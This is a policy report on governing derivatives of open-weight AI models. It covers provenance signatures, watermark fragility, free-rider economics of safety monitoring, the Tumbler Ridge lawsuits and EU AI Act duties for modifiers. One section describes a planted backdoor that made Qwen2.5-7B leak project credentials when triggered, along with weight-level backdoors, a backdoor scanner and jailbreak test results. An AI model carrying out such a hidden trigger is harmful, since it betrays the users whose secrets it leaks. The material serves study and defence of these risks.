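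Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, compression or the deletion of less important weights. These are routine steps in making a derivative, so a watermark may be lost even if no one tries to remove it. Some designs survive a good deal of tampering, but not distillation or a combination of changes meant to remove them. Researchers have no standard test of how well watermarks survive a realistic sequence of changes, so published detection rates are hard to compare across studies.

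### Why Microsoft and NVIDIA put origin before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises its main advice as "establish provenance before behavior". Under the guidance, companies should use cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published, and should record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. According to the guidance, no number of behavioural tests can show what a model is, only how it behaves.

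An experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which Help Net Security reported alongside the guidance, shows what the two companies had in mind. The researchers used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. When they ran the model through OpenAI's Codex programming tool and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. They concluded that "almost nothing you run today would notice". A company testing the model on ordinary programming tasks would have had no reason to include the trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe separately planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

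Detecting backdoors is a little more feasible than ProjectDiscovery suggested. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted the behaviour, so the scanner extracts memorised text and checks which fragments draw the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model files and works best when a trigger always produces the same output. It may therefore miss subtler backdoors.

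A signature check would catch a tampered copy passed off as Alibaba's own, if Alibaba had signed the original. It would do less for a company that knowingly chose a derivative, because someone who modifies a model can honestly sign it without realising that the training data contained a backdoor. The guidance also advises companies to watch for new variants of their models, changes to the sites that distribute them and newly reported vulnerabilities. Because corrected weights may arrive late, it recommends filters and access limits that a company can update quickly. This makes each deployer responsible for following news about a model's whole family, and a small firm may not have anyone to do it.

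### What researchers cannot yet trace

Casper and colleagues consider ecosystem-wide tracing desirable but infeasible with current methods. Mapping Hugging Face by comparing models in pairs would take millions of comparisons, and the site can receive thousands of new models in a day. Most methods also assume that a derivative has one parent, although merged models have several. Even when investigators know all the parents, they have no reliable way to measure how much each one contributed, which matters if only one parent was faulty. They also cannot systematically trace distillation between models with different architectures, and tracing is harder still when a modifier deliberately conceals a model's origin.

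Alternatively, developers could in principle use cryptographic methods to prove, without revealing their data, that they left out certain material or applied a particular safety procedure in training. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights currently takes far too much computation. Casper and colleagues expect these proofs to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if they come to need less computation.

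They also found no mention of provenance methods in the technical reports of the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released in 2025, or in those of several image and video generators. Developers may use methods they do not describe. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models in its catalogue, though the report on its Nemotron-Nano model does not discuss provenance. Still, incident investigators cannot rely on a mark that the developer has not disclosed. Regulators of biological medicines can ask for a product's name and batch number when a patient is harmed, but a language model's answer has no such label.

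### What governments can see, and the cost to privacy

A government can intercept messages in transit, gain access to a computer, or compel a company to hand over records. In Cases A and B, a developer or host may hold users' requests. The Entrepreneur opinion article *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes that under the American CLOUD Act, a provider subject to American law may have to disclose customers' data wherever it is stored. In Case C, the hub can identify an uploader's account but has no record of what people later asked the model.

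In Case D, investigators can examine only the machine itself. When a person types a request into a model running on the same computer, no message crosses a network and no company holds a copy. Police can seize the computer or, in Britain, seek a warrant for "equipment interference", the term for official hacking under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The *Equipment interference code of practice* (2025) explains when they need one. These powers help once the police suspect someone, but they would not reveal an unknown user of a private model.

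RUSI argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use such models, and that police need guidance and working relationships in place by then. The law is already hard to apply to hacking. Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to rethink the Investigatory Powers Act* says that Britain has no agreed procedures for hacking safely and reliably. Judges have had to guess what Parliament intended in situations it had not anticipated, including cases that relied on the French police's hacking of the EncroChat phone network. Access to one phone can expose a person's bank details, health records and private letters.

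Clearer powers would not necessarily be narrower. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that British intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It concluded that the Act leaves serious gaps now that the agencies probably use AI to summarise and sort what they collect. Private AI conversations could add a great deal of sensitive material to what they hold.

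Many people run models privately for good reasons. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Lawfare, running the model on its own hardware let the company guarantee that no sensitive data went elsewhere. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses of open models. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* notes that private use in Britain is lawful and requires no account with an AI company.

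How much monitoring reveals, and how much it intrudes on privacy, depends on where it happens. Testing files on a public hub intrudes little, because the uploader has already published them, and it can reveal dangerous abilities and undisclosed parent models before anyone is hurt. Monitoring at hosts is more intrusive, but the requests already pass through another company's machines, and the largest models are concentrated there. Monitoring private machines would be the most intrusive. In the SentinelOne and Censys study, 92.5 per cent of the system prompts that researchers could read raised no concern, and an official program to inspect private use would probably also collect data mostly from harmless users. Anyone who controls a computer can also remove reporting software from it, so the program would mainly monitor people who had no reason to remove it.

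## Why does monitoring of derivatives attract free riders?

Someone has to pay for testing model files, screening requests and following up complaints, but most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, whom economists call free riders. They are a particular problem with public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which the producer can't easily withhold from people who haven't paid. A lighthouse is the textbook example, because its owner can't hide the light from ships that don't pay.

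### Safety evidence as a public good

Published safety evidence about a model family fits this definition. Suppose a company builds a customer-service product on Qwen and discovers that the original model reveals passwords whenever a document contains a certain phrase. Once the company publishes this, every other firm with a Qwen derivative can check its own product, and one firm's use of the warning doesn't stop others from using it. The company could instead fix its own product and keep quiet, which would give its competitors no benefit but leave their customers exposed.

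How many others benefit from monitoring depends on what it finds. Evidence of an inherited ability or backdoor is useful to developers and users across the whole model family. Evidence that one medical derivative gives dangerous advice mainly helps its maker and customers, so they have more reason to pay for that monitoring themselves.

### A worthwhile programme that nobody funds

Suppose a monitoring programme for one model family would cost $10 million, and 20 firms with derivatives would each gain $1 million from it in avoided accidents. The total gain is $20 million, so the programme is worth running. But a firm that paid for it alone would spend $10 million to gain $1 million, so no firm pays for it alone.

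If all 20 firms split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000 and come out $500,000 ahead. A firm that stayed out while the other 19 went ahead would do better, because it would get the full $1 million benefit without paying, and every firm has this same reason to stay out. Eleven firms could fund the programme for about $909,000 each and make a small profit, but every firm would prefer to be among the nine that paid nothing. The firms could sign a contract that binds them only if enough others sign, which would protect them from paying for a programme that never starts. But they would first have to find one another, and modifiers of an open-weight model often don't know who else has modified it.

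Suppose the original developer, a large company, would also gain $6 million because faults in derivatives damage its reputation. The total gain rises to $26 million, but the developer would still lose $4 million if it paid for the programme alone. If its gain were above $10 million, it would fund the programme even if no one else contributed, and the 20 firms would benefit for free.

In practice a developer can buy monitoring in parts. Suppose the programme has four stages that each cost $2.5 million and bring the whole group gains of $13 million, $7 million, $4 million and $2 million. The developer receives 6/26 of each gain, or about $3.0 million, $1.6 million, $0.9 million and $0.5 million. It pays for only the first stage, although the group would profit from the first three. These figures are invented, but they suggest why free riding is likely to produce too little monitoring rather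 than none.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which a provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Safety training by the provider benefits every firm, while a firm's own safety training benefits only that firm. The provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, because the fees it negotiates don't capture all the value it creates. The economic model covers safety training rather than monitoring, and everyday errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice rather than catastrophes. It also assumes the provider earns income from every firm. A developer that lets people download its weights for free earns no fee from those who run them on their own machines, so its incentive to invest in safety is presumably weaker.

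### Why small groups of users miss rare harms

Separate monitoring by each firm would also work badly. Suppose that a harm strikes one user in 10,000. If p is the probability that any one user suffers it, the chance that at least one case occurs among n users is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

2,000 users: 1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 0.18

40,000 users: 1 − 0.9999^40,000 ≈ 0.98

If each of the 20 firms has 2,000 users, each firm has an 18 per cent chance of encountering the harm. Together they have 40,000 users and would expect about four cases. A second case matters a great deal because a single one can look like a fluke. The chance that at least one firm sees two or more cases is about 30 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for a record shared by all 20.

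A firm that sees no cases of a harm can still rule out only rates above a certain limit. Drug safety specialists estimate that limit with the "rule of three". If none of n users has suffered a harm, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the rate p that would produce no cases only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A firm with 2,000 users and no cases can therefore rule out only rates above one in 667, which is 15 times the true rate in this example. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, extends the rule to subgroups. If 200 of the firm's users are children, the limit for children is 1.5 per cent.

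This arithmetic assumes that someone notices and records every case. Before accepting a statement that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If users of an AI product reported only one case in ten, the chance of seeing any case among 40,000 users would fall from 98 to about 33 per cent. People who use a model to commit crimes don't report themselves, so user complaints would miss most misuse however many users there were.

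Pooling can also hide a fault that only one derivative has. Suppose 20 products have 2,000 users each, and one product harms one user in 1,000 while the others harm nobody. The pooled record would show about two cases among 40,000 users, or one in 20,000, which looks much less alarming. Each report therefore needs to name the derivative as well as its original model.

### Why modifiers, developers and hosts hold back

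Many modifiers rely on tests that the original developer ran before the modification. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that the lack of agreed responsibilities often leads to "finger-pointing" between organisations. Some modifiers are free riding, while others wrongly believe that the developer's results still apply. Better information would correct that mistake, but it would not make a firm pay for evidence it can get for free.

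When the original developers publish a model's weights, they lose much of their ability to monitor it and, unless the law says otherwise, no longer bear most of the cost of monitoring. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, developers often lack the practical means to enforce even their own terms of use. A developer that kept monitoring would earn little from it.

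Hosts can see requests, but they compete on price. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours more open releases, notes in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that any company with servers can offer the same open weights, and that competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Suppose a host spends $1.00 on computing for a block of text and charges $1.05. Monitoring that cost another five cents would take its entire margin. If it raised its price, customers could get the same model from another host. Much of the benefit of monitoring would go to people protected from fraud or hacking, who are not the host's customers. This may be one reason none of the five hosts that RUSI reviewed documented a compulsory filter, though the review did not examine their motives.

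### The penalty for knowing

A company may avoid monitoring even when it costs nothing, because a record of a danger can later become evidence against the company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress documentation unless rules require it. The paper cites advice to engineers on writing internal documents to minimise the risk of litigation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury findings from post-attack investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

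A duty to disclose risks can make this worse. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that customers benefit when firms must publish what they know about their products, but that firms have more reason to look for information if they may keep bad news to themselves. Suppose a test costs $1 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Good news raises profits by $3 million, and publishing bad news cuts them by $3 million. If the firm may stay silent, and customers don't take its silence as a bad sign, testing brings an expected profit of $0.5 million. If it must publish either result, it expects to lose $1 million, so it doesn't test and has nothing to disclose.

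Polinsky and Shavell found the same effect where firms are liable only for negligence (failing to take reasonable care). The effect disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. A duty to test also avoids the problem, because the firm can no longer choose to stay ignorant.

Lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, show how monitoring can create legal risk for an AI company. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. According to complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months earlier. The complaints allege that a safety team recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders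 overruled it and closed the account, after which she opened another.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police but did not (Fortune, 2026). It disputes parts of the plaintiffs' account, including who made the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province has also sued, accusing the company of negligence for not alerting the police and of designing an unsafe product.

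Much of the case against OpenAI depends on what its own monitoring found. If the killer had used an open-weight model on a host that never screened requests, no company would have had a warning that it could be blamed for ignoring. In the United States, therapists' duty to protect people whom a patient threatens comes from a case called Tarasoff, and Lawfare has discussed extending it to AI companies that determine a user to be dangerous. The duty depends on special knowledge of the danger. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* warns that companies might respond by monitoring less to avoid acquiring that knowledge.

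That is a prediction about AI companies, and the suits could also push them to monitor more. After the shooting, OpenAI committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, and British Columbia's claim about unsafe design doesn't depend only on what OpenAI knew. A court could also find a company negligent for failing to look.

### What modifiers say about safety

The most direct evidence comes from model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. *Safety Direction Adapter* covered 2,688 derivatives of four small models and found that 147 of their cards, about 5 per cent, documented a safety-related intention or measure. The share was 10 per cent among 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and 9 per cent among 132 derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers used a keyword filter and then a language model to read the cards, so they may have missed some that qualified.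 They also counted cards that describe removing a model's refusals, so the share describing a protective measure is smaller, and the share reporting a safety test is probably smaller still.

Surveys of popular models give much higher figures. Chae and colleagues found safety-related fields in the documentation of 75 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, but these often contained only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65 per cent of 100 model cards mentioned a safety evaluation, often superficially. Many popular models come from large original developers, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, Chae and colleagues found that popularity explained less than one per cent of the variation in how much governance information a model's documentation contained, and that the developer's identity mattered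 much more. If customers were demanding better safety documentation, popular models would probably have more of it.

Documentation also gets thinner as models pass from one modifier to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, of which 67 per cent had a model card. Cards were shorter further down the family trees, and more of them were templates or automatically generated text.

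Some developers who modify models know things about them that users don't. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed 300 fine-tuned models and found no model card that reported how often the training procedure produces a bad model. Repeating the same training can give different results, because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. When the researchers repeatedly trained a program to detect invented answers, about one attempt in five fell below their standard, and some were little better than guessing. Such a detector may flag nothing, and users can't tell this apart from a working detector that found nothing wrong. Whoever runs the training can count the failures, but the harm from them falls on users.

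Figures on monitoring after release are scarcer. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites surveys in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9 per cent of small firms, monitored their AI systems for accuracy, drift (a gradual change in performance) and misuse. It also reports that only 9 per cent of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. These figures cover AI systems in general and don't separate derivatives from originals.

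There is little direct evidence of free riding. A missing note on a model card doesn't prove that nobody tested the model, and a hobbyist whose model has no users has little to monitor. Lack of money or knowledge would also produce sparse cards. A better test would compare similar modifiers to see whether they monitor less when the original developer monitors more. None of these surveys makes that comparison.

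### Why some monitoring happens anyway

A firm that sells a product has its own reasons to monitor it. Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers unqualified legal advice. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from the others, so competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. This is consistent with the argument about hosts, which concerns a different harm. A bad answer to a customer costs the agency money, while a host may lose nothing when a customer uses its service to defraud someone else.

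Original developers also monitor derivatives where they keep control. Besides the account checks described earlier, OpenAI appears to test models that customers fine-tune on its service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini there, the log included a usage-policy evaluation before the model became available. The fine-tuned models were safer than the original on average, though results varied a good deal. One fine-tuning run cost only $17.42, so in Case A even a cheap derivative can receive some safety testing.

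Outsiders also do a good deal of testing, and the Manhattan Institute describes several examples. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, while American models complied with 8 per cent. CrowdStrike found that mentioning subjects such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. The consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government.

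CrowdStrike and Booz Allen sell security services, so the publicity from their findings gives them a reason to produce a public good without charging for it. But outsiders tend to test famous original models. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, and testing every one, even at $1,000 each, would cost about $151 million. Pratt and Tanjaya found that outsiders were also the main source of information about how people use models, through surveys, journalism and collections of conversations. They found little evidence that anyone was tracking the use of open models.

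An original developer can in turn free ride on outsiders. In the four-stage example, suppose outside researchers pay $2.5 million for the first stage. The second stage costs the same but would gain the developer only $1.6 million, so the developer now spends nothing and the total amount of monitoring does not change.

Regulation that applies only to the modifier can also encourage free riding. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an original developer and a modifier who each invest in a product's safety and share the revenue. Suppose the product earns $2 million for each unit of safety, they split this equally, and raising safety by x units costs 0.5x² million dollars. Without regulation, each adds one unit and makes a profit of $1.5 million, so the product's safety is 2. If a rule requires the modifier's finished product to reach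 1.8, the developer can stop investing, because the modifier must then supply all 1.8 units. The modifier spends $1.62 million and keeps $0.18 million, while the developer's profit rises to $1.8 million. The product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

The example assumes a fixed split of revenue, and a standard above 2 would raise safety rather than lower it. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both parties could improve safety and leave both better off. In Tsoy's model, which adds competition among the downstream firms, minimum standards raised safety investment wherever in the supply chain they applied, so the backfiring effect did not appear. However, strict standards reduced profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

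### Four general remedies

A mandate, meaning a legal duty to monitor, report or both, helps with price competition because every host that obeys it has similar costs. But applying it separately to each of the 20 firms could be wasteful. Twenty complete programmes would cost $200 million, and 20 cheap ones would each cover too few users to detect rare harms. A mandate would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader.

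Under shared cost, everyone who benefits pays for a single programme. If each paid in proportion to its gain, the 20 firms would contribute about $385,000 each and the original developer about $2.3 million, and all of them would gain more than they paid. Someone must be able to compel payment, as in fee-funded drug surveillance and the compulsory sharing of test costs in some other industries. Finding and billing small contributors might cost more than they would pay.

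With public provision, a government pays for testing out of taxes and publishes the results. It does not need the firms' agreement, and it can test a free model that no company sells. But a public laboratory cannot see users' requests unless hosts supply them, and developers may cut their own testing if the government does it.

Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it, which gives companies a reason to prevent even harms that no regulator has thought of. It does little when victims can't trace the model that injured them or when its maker has no money. If liability depends on what a company knew, it also further penalizes companies for learning about harms. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences when they report risks. *Underwriting the Agent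 Economy* recommends that governments make it easy to report incidents voluntarily and anonymously, but it warns against giving companies blanket immunity in return for certification.

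## What does EU law require of original developers and of those who modify their models?

The European Union relies on two of these remedies, mandates and liability. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI. Its new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by defective products, including software. Both laws can treat someone who changes a product as its maker. For general-purpose models, the regulators who apply the Act look mainly at how much computation the change took, while the Directive's test is whether the change made the product more dangerous. Under the compute test, very few modifiers have to monitor their models.

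### Duties that come with releasing a model

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. A "provider" is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it.

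A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large body of data.

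According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. None of these duties involves monitoring the model after release.

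Monitoring duties begin with models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, cited an estimate that 11 companies worldwide had models above this threshold in April 2025.

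Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model or appoint a representative. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. To qualify for the exemption, they must make the weights and basic information about the model public, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or requires companies with many users to sign a separate agreement, or if people can use it only through the developer's own paid website. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer who publishes the weights of such a model has the same monitoring and reporting duties as the developer of a closed one.

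### Monitoring and incident reports under the Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must show the AI Office that they comply in another way, and can expect more questions from it.

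Signatories promise to monitor each model that poses systemic risk, from its release until they stop offering it. The Code suggests methods but does not require any particular one. Several would work for an open-weight model, such as collecting users' complaints, paying people who find flaws, and searching software repositories, malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse. A signatory that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there too. Signatories must also give enough independent researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to give access.

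When a signatory learns that its model contributed to a serious incident, or has good reason to suspect it, a deadline for an initial report begins to run:

| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
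| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports should cover the chain of events, the model outputs that led to the harm, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer of an open-weight model will often be unable to report the outputs or the safeguard failures, because it has no record of the requests.

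The Code asks signatories to make it easy for modifiers, firms that build on the model, users and others to report incidents to them or to the authorities. This is the Code's most direct provision on derivatives, but it binds only the original developer, so a modifier who notices a problem has no duty under the Code to pass it on. The reporting deadlines start only when the developer knows its model was involved. If Composer 2 had contributed to a death before Anysphere disclosed the model's origin, a developer in Moonshot's position would have had no reason to connect the death with its own model, and the ten-day deadline would not have started.

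Publishing the weights changes some other commitments. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. Before release, they must choose safeguards robust enough against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. The Code mentions delaying publication as one option. If the systemic risk later proves unacceptable, the signatory must act, for example by withdrawing or recalling the model, but neither step removes copies people have already downloaded.

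### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission decided that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

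Modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, compare their own compute with a fixed figure. If the original poses systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22.

Suppose an original model took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it well above the level for systemic risk, and a firm fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP. The threshold is:

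5×10^25 / 3 ≈ 1.67×10^25 FLOP

The firm does not become a provider, because its fine-tune used 0.02 per cent of the original's compute and falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 1,700. Even if the firm did not know the original's compute, the fine-tune would fall short of the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^24 FLOP by a factor of about 330.

If one processor performs 10^15 operations a second, 100 processors would complete the 10^22 FLOP fine-tune in little more than a day, while 10,000 would need about 19 days to reach the threshold. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP would not reach the threshold for any model that meets the usual definition of general-purpose, because the lowest possible threshold for such a model is about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

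A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess its risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the modified model as a whole, not only to the modifier's changes.

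A modifier might also turn a model without systemic risk into one with it. Suppose the original took 8×10^24 FLOP to train and a company trains it for another 3×10^24. The company becomes a provider because it has added more than a third of the original's training compute. Under the guidelines, the original's compute also counts towards the new model's total. This brings the total to 1.1×10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold.

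Companies can also become providers without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider. A European firm could therefore take on duties that the original developer avoided, while knowing much less about how the model was made.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can definitively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its own enforcement on them and has promised to review them as technology and the market change.

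### Is compute a good measure of who should be responsible?

A numerical rule lets modifiers work out whether the law applies to them before they start, and the guidelines accept estimates of compute within 30 per cent. A rule based on measured danger would require every modifier to test its model to find out. A Commission spokesperson defended the similar threshold for general-purpose models on these grounds, saying in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies should find it fairly easy to check. A rule without a number would be vague. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a lawyers' commentary on Technology's Legal Edge, noted that the guidelines say little about what a "significant change" is.

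The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold could therefore apply to a modification of a large model but not to the same modification of a small one. The Commission's April 2025 draft did use fixed numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it presumed that anyone who used more than about 3×10^21 FLOP to modify a model was a provider. The firm in the example used 10^22 FLOP, so it would have had to document its changes under the draft.

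Compute is a poor guide to danger, and the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Davidson and colleagues found that a change that uses little compute can add a good deal of ability, and refusals are even easier to remove. A person who strips the refusals from a model with systemic risk probably changes its risk more than a company that spends months teaching it Finnish, yet only the company might cross the compute threshold.

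Because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's compute, even very large modifications to the largest models can fall below it. In the example, a modifier could use 10^25 FLOP, as much as the Act treats as a sign of systemic risk in a new model, and remain below the threshold of 1.67×10^25. If the original's developer had kept its compute secret and the modifier could not estimate it, the same modification would be three times the fallback figure. Successive modifications may also fall below the threshold. If four modifiers each add a tenth of the original's compute, the final model has had 40 per cent more training, but none of the four modifiers has come near the one-third threshold.

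The rule makes more sense for documentation than for monitoring. A modification that uses a lot of compute has usually used a lot of data, which is what the public summary covers. The risk of harm depends much more on what the training taught the model than on how much compute it used. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could find that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. If it did so regularly, however, the threshold would no longer provide the certainty that justifies having one.

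The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. For smaller changes, most of the burden stays with the original developer. The Commission argues that those who make large modifications should be responsible for them because the original developer could not reasonably foresee how they would affect its model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should anticipate smaller changes, including the removal of refusals. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show one way to do this.

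### When a modifier builds a high-risk system

A modifier can take on much heavier duties under a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, these include systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border management. They also include safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices.

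Under Article 25 of the Act, someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The amount of compute used doesn't matter, so a firm that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants would become a provider even if it had changed only the instructions. A system's purpose depends largely on what its provider tells customers. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider describes it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

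Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse evidence about how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and two for the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These are the Act's closest equivalents to the duties medicines law places on drug companies, and they fall on the firm that sells the finished system.

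The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems in service before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so some products may go unmonitored for years.

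Legal commentators disagree about whether the delay covers Articles 72 and 73. The delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and those two articles are in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for systems in products such as medical devices. But the later dates seem the better reading, because Section 1 contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and until those apply it is hard to see which systems the monitoring duties could cover.

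The Omnibus also clarifies that when another company takes over the role of a system's provider, the original provider must supply it with technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use could be enough to avoid them.

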